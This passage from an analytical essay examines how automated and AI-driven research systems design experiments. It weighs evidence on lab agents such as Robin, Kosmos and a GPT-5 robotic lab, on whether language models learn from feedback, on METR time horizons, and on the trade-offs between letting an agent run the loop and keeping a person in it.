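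Huseynzade found exactly how much extra work each lost round adds in a different problem, which resembles a treasure hunt. There are five rooms with 100 boxes each, and the right box in one room contains the number of the right box in the next. Someone who opens one box per round needs five rounds and five boxes. With four rounds, the searcher has to open every box in one of the rooms, which brings the total to 104. With one round, the total is 401. Each lost round adds 99 boxes, and no choice of boxes reduces this. In the temperature search, going from ten rounds to five adds only five tests. A laboratory should therefore know how its results depend on one another before it decides how large to make its batches.

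Slow experiments can also benefit from using the results so far to decide when to stop. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a trial whose results are checked as it runs can often end after a fraction of the sample a fixed trial would use. If some treatments prove harder to measure than others, assigning more participants to them can give gains of 50 percent or more over equal groups.

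### Policies trained in advance

Other experiments are too fast for the calculations. In a psychology test, the next question should depend on the answers so far, but a participant won't wait ten minutes while a program updates its beliefs and compares possible questions. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, moved the heavy computing to before the experiment. They train a neural network roughly as follows:

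1. The program draws a possible truth at random from the initial beliefs, for example a participant with a certain memory span.
2. The network chooses a first question, and a simulator produces an answer that such a participant might give.
3. The network receives the question and answer and chooses the next question, until the simulated experiment is over.
4. The program estimates how much information the whole series gained and adjusts the network to increase it.

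After training on many simulated experiments, the network can take a participant's real answers so far and return the next question in milliseconds. Researchers can use the same network for every participant, so they need to train it only once.

Training on the whole series also avoids a weakness of choosing the best single experiment at each step. Suppose a laboratory has time for two tests to find out whether two samples come from the same batch of material, and each sample is equally likely to come from batch 1 or batch 2. Analysing one sample reveals nothing about whether they match, so its expected gain is zero. Comparing the handwriting on the labels gives the right answer three times out of four, for a gain of 0.19 bits. A program that looks only one step ahead therefore compares the handwriting first, and analysing one sample afterwards adds nothing. Analysing both samples would have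 given the full answer, 1 bit. Rainforth and colleagues report that trained policies gained more information than one-step methods in several experiments, partly because they plan ahead and partly because they avoid errors in the updates.

Rainforth and colleagues describe later extensions of the idea, including iDAD, which works with simulators that can produce results but can't calculate how likely a result is, and versions that train the policy by reinforcement learning. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites more recent work, including Step-DAD, which keeps adjusting the policy during the real experiment, and ALINE and JADAI, which train the choice of experiments together with the interpretation of the data.

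All of these methods depend on the simulator, and Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive designs can go badly wrong when the model doesn't fit reality. Suppose a network has trained only on reactions with a single upper temperature limit. It would probably learn something close to repeated halving. If it is then used on a reaction that works only at the lowest setting and between settings 600 and 650, its test at setting 513 will fail and it will search lower. Every further test will fail, and the network will report a limit at the bottom of the range. A chemist who knew of similar reactions might try a few higher settings before accepting this. Long series of experiments and problems with very many adjustable quantities are also still difficult for trained policies.

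A tool could deliver a trained network as a single answer, but somebody or something still has to run each experiment and enter the result. Gwern cites the advantages of adaptive design in his case for agents over tools, but those advantages only show that results must reach whoever chooses the next experiment. In the temperature search, a chemist can do this with a pencil by testing the middle setting, crossing out half the range, and repeating this ten times.

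## Research systems, from single answers to full cycles

Most research questions are less well defined than the temperature search. Someone usually has to read what others have found, think of an explanation, design a test and work out what a messy result means. Research systems now do some or all of this, and they differ mainly in how much of the cycle they complete before a person takes over.

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, gives a single answer and stops. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program predicts the protein's folded shape and how reliable each part of the prediction is. This is similar to asking a route planner for directions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so a new query needs no new experiment. The biologist then decides what to do with the shape, such as looking for a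 drug that fits into it.

A search of the scientific literature can work the same way. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes two agents, Crow and Falcon, that the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse uses for this. Such an agent may loop through many searches, basing each on what it has just read. But it only reads and reports, and the scientist decides what to do next, so in practice it serves as a tool.

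### Proposals that people test

Google's Co-Scientist suggests what to investigate. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can attach hundreds of earlier papers. The system then works roughly as follows:

1. It turns the goal into settings, such as whether every hypothesis has to be new.
2. Several agents built on Gemini, Google's language model, write hypotheses and criticise them.
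3. The hypotheses compete in a tournament, and the agents keep refining them.
4. The scientist receives a set of research proposals.

None of these steps involves a new measurement. Scientists have tested some of the proposals, including one that certain existing drugs might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, which laboratory tests on cells confirmed. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake a proposal that is ready for testing for a scientific discovery. The leukaemia work calls for caution even after the cell tests, because many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

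### Results that people bring back

FutureHouse's Robin also proposes experiments, but it continues once people have run them. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. The agents Crow and Falcon searched the literature, and Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, suggesting drugs called ROCK inhibitors to do this. People tested the compounds in the laboratory, and another agent, Finch, analysed the data so that Robin could propose what to test next.

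After repeated rounds, a drug called ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tested. A follow-up experiment measured gene activity in the cells and suggested that a gene called ABCA1 partly explains the effect.

*Robin* (2025) acknowledges that other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease and for related eye conditions. It claims only that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on waste clearance. The experiments used cells, so they don't show that ripasudil helps patients.

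Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spinout Edison Scientific, works on data that people have already collected. It analyses a dataset, reads related papers, records its findings in a shared "world model" and chooses further analyses. Its experiments are calculations, so it can run many rounds without waiting for a laboratory. But it can't make new measurements, which may be needed to follow up a surprising pattern.

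According to the statement of contributions in *Kosmos* (2025), the six scientists who designed the case studies and evaluated the system's discoveries had also supplied or prepared data. They knew the data well enough to catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, but a blind review by people with no stake in the datasets would be stronger evidence.

### Laboratories that run the experiments

Machines were running full research cycles long before large language models existed. In *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist* (2004), Ross King and colleagues described a system that investigated what particular yeast genes do. It formed hypotheses, chose an experiment and had a robot grow yeast strains that each lacked a gene. If a strain grew only with a certain nutrient, for example, the system discarded the hypotheses that predicted otherwise. It then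 chose the next experiment.

The system considered both the cost of an experiment and how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses, and it chose about as well as people did. Always picking the cheapest experiment cost three times as much, and picking at random cost a hundred times as much. However, the system was rediscovering parts of a process biologists already understood. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that its successor, Adam, proposed and tested new functions for yeast genes, and that King's team confirmed its conclusions by hand.

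The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory did something similar with inorganic materials in 2023. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns and proposed a new recipe if the first one failed. Its developers originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own position. The robots had made real powders, but the software that analyzed the X-ray patterns wasn't reliable enough to identify them. An agent with this weakness can complete every step of its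 loop and still record a failure as a success.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks later connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and announced it in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each of them worked for one of the two companies, so the results are self-reported.

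Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A laboratory breaks open bacteria, mixes the extract with DNA for the protein it wants and adds salts, sugars and other ingredients. The aim was to lower the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein that laboratories often use for tests. Each round went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, usually with 78 recipes in four wells each.
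2. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the wells glowed.
4. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote laboratory notes and designed the next plates.

The team completed six rounds in six months, and it also changed the conditions along the way:

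| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better extract and DNA, internet access, more data, the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Few changes |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide for selecting designs |

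(Smith and colleagues give the total as 29,527 recipes, although the rounds add up to 28,008.)

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best previously published recipe ($698), and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. The figures for the older recipe came from the publication that described it, so differences between the laboratories may explain some of the gap.

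Some of the saving also had little to do with GPT-5's choices. Extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the older recipe. The robots put the same amounts of both into every well, and these amounts were smaller than in the older recipe. From the published figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one, and extract and DNA account for roughly five sixths of the difference. At the old yield, the cheaper mixture would have lowered the price to about $535 per gram, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the reduction. Getting more protein out of less extract is a real improvement, but the team had also made the extract better.

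The largest changes came between the third and fourth rounds, and any of them could have caused the jump in performance that followed. GPT-5 wasn't simply copying the published recipe, though, because it had already requested some of the cheaper ingredients that the recipe relied on.

Staff prepared and loaded the materials, wrote the robots' instructions and reformulated solutions that were forming solids. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. In the robots' plates, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein. Another of the best recipes worked less well for other proteins. The team tried twelve, of which a standard test showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

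The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations of the work significant, but GPT-5 designed experiments for a real laboratory for months with few serious mistakes. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design faults, according to Smith and colleagues. In one, a unit conversion error left the wells with no added ingredients except glucose and ribose, and they produced no protein.

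### Research done on computers

An agent doing research on AI itself can complete the full research cycle without lab equipment or a robot, because it can write code, run it on rented processors and read the result.

Agents do best when a program can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases in which agents outperformed human experts on such tasks, including work on training small language models. An agent can try a change, keep it if the score rises and try another. It doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking or whether a disappointing result means the whole approach is wrong.

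The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, attempts a whole study, from the idea to the finished paper. In 2025, its developers entered three of its papers in blind review for a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This is weak evidence of research ability because review decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another major AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process.

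Kirgis and colleagues therefore used reviewers who knew the problems well. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent that used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect, for models such as TabPFN that make predictions from tables, when new data differ from the data the model is relying on.

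Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on calls to the language model. It also had separate credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Eleven collaborators had predicted how the engineering would go, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

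The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 out of 6 for personas and 1 out of 6 for TabPFN. They found the literature reviews impressive and the initial hypotheses reasonable, and each paper contained something of minor interest. But the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions went too far. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

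The agents had plenty of feedback but used it badly. The TabPFN agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the rest writing about the failure. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the original authors, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

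The task required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real-world dataset to test on, but it also ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution.

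Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These biases could have lowered a score, but they probably don't explain two clear rejections for faults that the AI reviewers had also noticed. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

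The companies' own figures sound more impressive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour range still needed human intervention.

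These figures are compatible with the two rejections, because someone at Anthropic or OpenAI has usually chosen the question before an agent starts, and many of the tasks have results that are easy to check. But outsiders can't verify the figures, and the companies' documents don't always include the same information. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. The model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this.

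### Do the systems use their results?

An agent that runs every step of the loop might still ignore the results. If a language model's training data already covered which genes are likely to matter, the model can make good choices in round five without having learned anything from the first four.

To test for this, researchers can shuffle the results. For example, they tell the model that gene A had the effect they measured for gene B. Shuffling keeps the number of successes the same but removes the pattern. If the model still finds as many useful genes as before, the feedback wasn't helping.

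Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model picks genes to switch off in human cells. They used five existing datasets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes, and simulated the experiments by looking up the results. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and tried to find the several hundred "hits", genes with a strong effect. Averaged over the five datasets, it found this many:

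| Language model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

The true results didn't help any of the three. Picking genes at random would have found about 31 hits. The two small models hardly beat that, so their results are weak evidence about stronger models. Claude did much better than chance, presumably because of what it already knew about genes. Gupta and colleagues concluded that current language models don't design experiments from feedback in practice. They proposed a hybrid in which the language model suggests where to look and an ordinary program tests the most similar genes nearby.

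Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, challenged this conclusion with newer models. They work for Owkin, a company that develops AI for biology. Their task used images of cells and about 8,000 genes, with 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and they ran 800 simulated campaigns. On average, the campaigns found this many hits:

| Information given to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
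|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | – | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| More detailed results and a running list of hypotheses | – | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0. With Sonnet 4.6, the true results clearly helped, and shuffling them removed the benefit. With Sonnet 4.5, the small gain could have been chance. About 45 percent of the genes Sonnet 4.5 named weren't on the list of available genes, compared with 9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The program replaced unlisted genes with random ones, so even Sonnet 4.5's good ideas often went untested. The newer model differs in many other ways, so keeping to the list more closely may not fully explain the improvement.

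The program also helped the model by listing the letters that most often began the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so ordinary code helped find the pattern. This makes it harder to tell how much the language model would have learned unaided, though the comparison with shuffled results still holds. Wainrib and colleagues also compared the model with a form of Bayesian optimisation, which found 19.5 hits, but they describe their version as deliberately conservative.

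Other recent experiments mostly agree that newer models react to results. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a language model choose training settings for neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores of settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case. Its first choice was already good, so it used prior knowledge as well as feedback. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed explanations for data, and the final predictions were most accurate when the model received numerical feedback on its earlier proposals.

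Reacting to results doesn't always improve a system's performance. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared repeated calls to Claude Opus 5 with a single call on 36 existing sets of protein measurements. In the comparison that split the proteins at random, the score for finding good proteins was 0.391 with repeated calls and 0.390 with one. *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the results for one part of its system while the other parts kept the true ones. It found no clear difference, but with only six pairs of runs, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

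In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Genentech accept that the findings conflict, and describe a system designed to depend less on which are right. A language model chooses the genes for the first three of ten rounds, when general knowledge matters most, and then a separate neural network takes over. They trained the network on 1,349 earlier experiments specifically to use results as they come in. On 20 later experiments, the combination found 27.7 percent of the hits after testing about 5 percent of the genes, 5.67 times as many as random choice. In one example, the network found 11 hits in the fourth round with the earlier results and 7 without them. The design broadly resembles the hybrid that Gupta and colleagues proposed, and it seems a sensible approach while the evidence on language models is mixed.

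Agents also have trouble revising an expected answer when the data don't support it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed or reversed the evidence for the expected answer in biological datasets. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents detected the loss but still earned 77 percent of the marks for the original answer. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but when the evidence was reversed, in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict.

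*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has similar examples from chemistry. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, noted that the measured signal came from three, and kept its answer.

An agent that interprets each result correctly still has to decide what to measure next. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu and Peng (2026) had agents experiment on simulated systems to find out what causes what, and traced 94.5 percent of the agents' mistakes to the choice of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. Giving the agents more resources didn't reliably solve the problem.

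One such choice is whether to try something new or repeat a promising test. Suppose two proteins have true values of 8.0 and 7.5, and each measurement is typically off by 7.3 percent. After one measurement of each, the worse protein looks better 27 percent of the time. With four measurements of each, this falls to 11 percent, but the six extra measurements could have gone to six other proteins.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how five language models handle this. Each model had 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Most candidates don't work at all, and the simulated laboratory rejects them. The models ran without called programs and had no memory except the list of past orders and results. The researchers compared them with a simple rule that makes small changes to the best candidate so far and repeats some tests. They used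 an artificial problem and real data on proteins, including one called GB1. On both of these, the best possible score was 8.76:

| | Repeated tests, artificial problem | Final choice | Repeated tests, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
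| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

All five models narrowly lost to the simple rule on the artificial problem. The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after the runs, using whatever had worked best. The differences were much larger on GB1. DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different proteins per campaign, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the rule on GB1, but its lead was uncertain.

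The models that repeated too many tests seem to have run out of new candidates to suggest. Giving them a tidy summary of their past results hardly changed what they did, but when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated fewer tests, and on GB1 the two weakest models closed most of the gap to the simple rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and often chose a winner it had measured only once. Replacing its last round with repeat tests of its best candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong one, so an agent like this would have to check promising results throughout the campaign.

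## Whether a machine or a person should run the loop

A person can take an agent's place in the loop by reading each result and querying a tool again. The work then has to wait for the person, but the person may catch mistakes that the agent would have built on.

### What the waiting costs

Suppose a chemist plans 20 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two hours. An agent that starts every round as soon as the last one ends finishes in

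20 × 2 = 40 hours.

Now suppose a tool proposes the rounds and the chemist takes 16 hours to respond to each result, which is the time from five in the afternoon to nine the next morning. The series takes

20 × (2 + 16) = 360 hours,

or 15 days instead of less than two. If a round takes *t* hours and the person takes *w* hours to respond, the whole series takes 1 + *w*/*t* times as long as it would without the person. The same delay can therefore be ruinous or hardly noticeable:

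| Length of one round | 20 rounds without waiting | With 16 hours of waiting each time | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a test of some code) | 1.7 hours | 322 hours | 193 |
| 2 hours | 40 hours | 360 hours | 9 |
| 20 hours | 400 hours | 720 hours | 1.8 |
| 2 weeks | 6,720 hours | 7,040 hours | 1.05 |

The GPT-5 protein project ran six rounds in six months, so waiting 16 hours for a person after each round would have added four days.

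*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain the problem. Speeding up one step can save at most the time that step took. The reactions take 40 of the series' 360 hours, so an instant reactor would shorten the series by 11 percent. Eliminating the chemist's response time would shorten it by 89 percent.

The chemist can save most of that time without handing over the loop. A chemist who works from nine to five, responds at once and starts one more round before going home can fit in five rounds a day. The 20 rounds then take 82 hours, from Monday morning to Thursday evening. If a program instead runs five rounds at a time and the chemist reviews the results only after each group, the 20 rounds take 104 hours.

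Other projects can use the reactor during the wait. Each project needs it for 2 hours out of every 18, so nine can take turns. Each project still takes 15 days, but the laboratory runs as many experiments as it would with agents. The chemist's time becomes the limit. If each review takes 15 minutes, the nine projects need 45 hours of reviewing in about eleven working days, which is roughly half of the chemist's time.

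### How mistakes add up

The delay may be worth it if the machine makes mistakes. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, and it gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

With 99.9 percent reliability per step, it rises to about 90 percent.

This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task, but the agent can often notice a mistake and repeat the step. If a check after every step catches nine mistakes out of ten, only about one step in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed. The chance of success is then about 90 percent again, although the agent makes mistakes as often as before. The extra work consists of the checks and, on average, about one repeated step.

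Checking often also helps. Suppose that checks never miss a mistake. With a single check at the end of a 100-step task, an agent that must start again after any mistake needs 273 steps on average to complete the task correctly. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the faulty block and needs 111 on average. If a person does these checks and takes 16 hours over each, they add about 177 hours of waiting. Where a program can test the work in seconds, the wait is much shorter.

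Some mistakes can't be undone, such as using up the last of a sample. If this is true of one mistake in ten, the agent that checks after every step succeeds only 83 percent of the time. The checks may also miss mistakes, because a language model that misreads an instruction can easily misread it again while checking its own work. If its checks catch only half of the mistakes, the chance of success is 61 percent.

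### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has the best-known measurements of how agents do on long tasks. It times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two figures for each model. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80 percent of the time. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works.

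*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50 percent horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's margin of error for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few harder ones to test it on. The method seems fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a revised set of tasks, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

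A 50 percent chance of success isn't enough for most work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks. If it failed at a constant rate, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 3.9 hours and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real agents don't follow this pattern exactly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

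*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This fits the 100-step calculation, since small improvements in either have a large effect on long tasks.

The tasks differ from laboratory work in ways that probably make the agents look more capable than they would be in a lab. They all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to address this limitation with data on self-driving and computer use, but much of that data was less robust. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR itself acknowledged: a program scores every task automatically, the agent never interacts with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes have consequences in only a few tasks. On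 most days, a chemist with 5 grams of a rare compound has to deal with both scarcity and the consequences of mistakes.

Data from inside the AI companies suggest much shorter task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures on staff's own work to estimate that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80 percent of the time. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. A METR-style horizon estimated from the models' general benchmark scores would be 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

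Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. Naam's comparison depends on an estimated horizon and his own adjustment, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the direction is plausible because real assignments are vaguer than test tasks.

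METR has since tried to include vaguer work. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse when the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

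Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", compares costs directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each one percent of extra speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively.

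This is one contest, and METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of the human work is very uncertain. The agents also started from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. Still, the result suggests a reasonable division of work, in which agents try the cheap ideas and people take over when progress becomes expensive.

### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

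An agent doesn't have to reconsider its plan after every result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, a study presented at the CAIS conference on agentic systems, tested how much this matters for answering questions from databases and documents. One of their examples asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. An agent can plan all four steps at the start:

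1. Look up Google's number of employees.
2. Find Instagram's parent company.
3. Look up that company's number of employees.
4. Compare the two numbers.

The full-plan agent wrote a list of steps, each of which called a program. Step 3 could refer to "the result of step 2" before that result was known. The agent ran the whole list and wrote a new plan only if a call failed. The step-by-step agent chose one call, read the result and then chose the next. Both agents used the same language models, programs and sample solutions, so they differed mainly in how they planned.

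The researchers used about 3,000 questions and repeated every test three times. KQA Pro is a set of questions about a structured database, while the HotpotQA questions require searching Wikipedia, with up to five questions combined into one task. The agents gave this percentage of correct answers:

| Language model | KQA Pro, full plan | KQA Pro, step by step | HotpotQA, full plan | HotpotQA, step by step |
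|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 80.6 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1 | 91.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 | 84.8 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8 | 87.0 | 54.5 | 51.9 |

Overall, neither method was clearly more accurate, but the full plans generally needed only a third to a half as many input tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and its provider charges for. The step-by-step agent needed more because it has to reread the question, the program descriptions and the history before every call. On KQA Pro, with 27 programs to describe, it used up to 4.7 times as many as the full plans.

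Otani and colleagues tested whether looking at every result helps more when calls often fail. They made the called programs less forgiving, for example by returning only the top search result instead of ten. Both methods usually lost a similar amount of accuracy, but Gemini 3 Flash did much worse step by step because it kept making the same failed call. When a search for director John Schlesinger's occupations failed, it reworded the query, failed again and then repeated the reworded query exactly. With a full plan, it moved on to the other director in the question and came back later with a better query. In the harder HotpotQA test, Gemini repeated a call in 67 percent of tasks step by step and in 14 percent with full plans. The researchers suspect that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes a model less likely to get stuck.

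Planning step by step did score higher in some cases. Qwen3 gained almost 10 points on HotpotQA, and GPT-4.1-mini gained 3. Otani and colleagues also expect it to be better for exploratory tasks, where the agent must learn something before it can plan its next steps. The temperature search is an extreme example, because a fixed plan needs a hundred times as many tests. Otani and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, which found that the better method depended on the task, though it used reasoning tasks that didn't involve calling programs.

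Their full-plan agent also had a clear signal for when to make a new plan, because a failed call returned an error or no valid answer. A laboratory might lack such a signal. For example, a chemical reaction that gives half the expected yield doesn't return an error message. To use the same method in research, someone has to decide in advance which results are surprising enough to stop the plan.

Other researchers blame step-by-step planning for failures on long tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that it makes agents choose whatever looks best now, which works over a few steps but fails when early actions have delayed consequences. They studied this in predictable, structured settings, where planning ahead is easiest. Wei, Dong and colleagues, in *Beyond ReAct*, have one model plan the whole task before any tool calls begin, to avoid getting stuck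 in solutions that are only locally good. Si, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, train a separate planner to help agents avoid "brainless trial-and-error". The last two groups are promoting their own methods, so their papers are weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

A full plan also has to be good. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *Agent Planning Benchmark* and found systematic weaknesses in making long plans and in recognising when a task had no solution.

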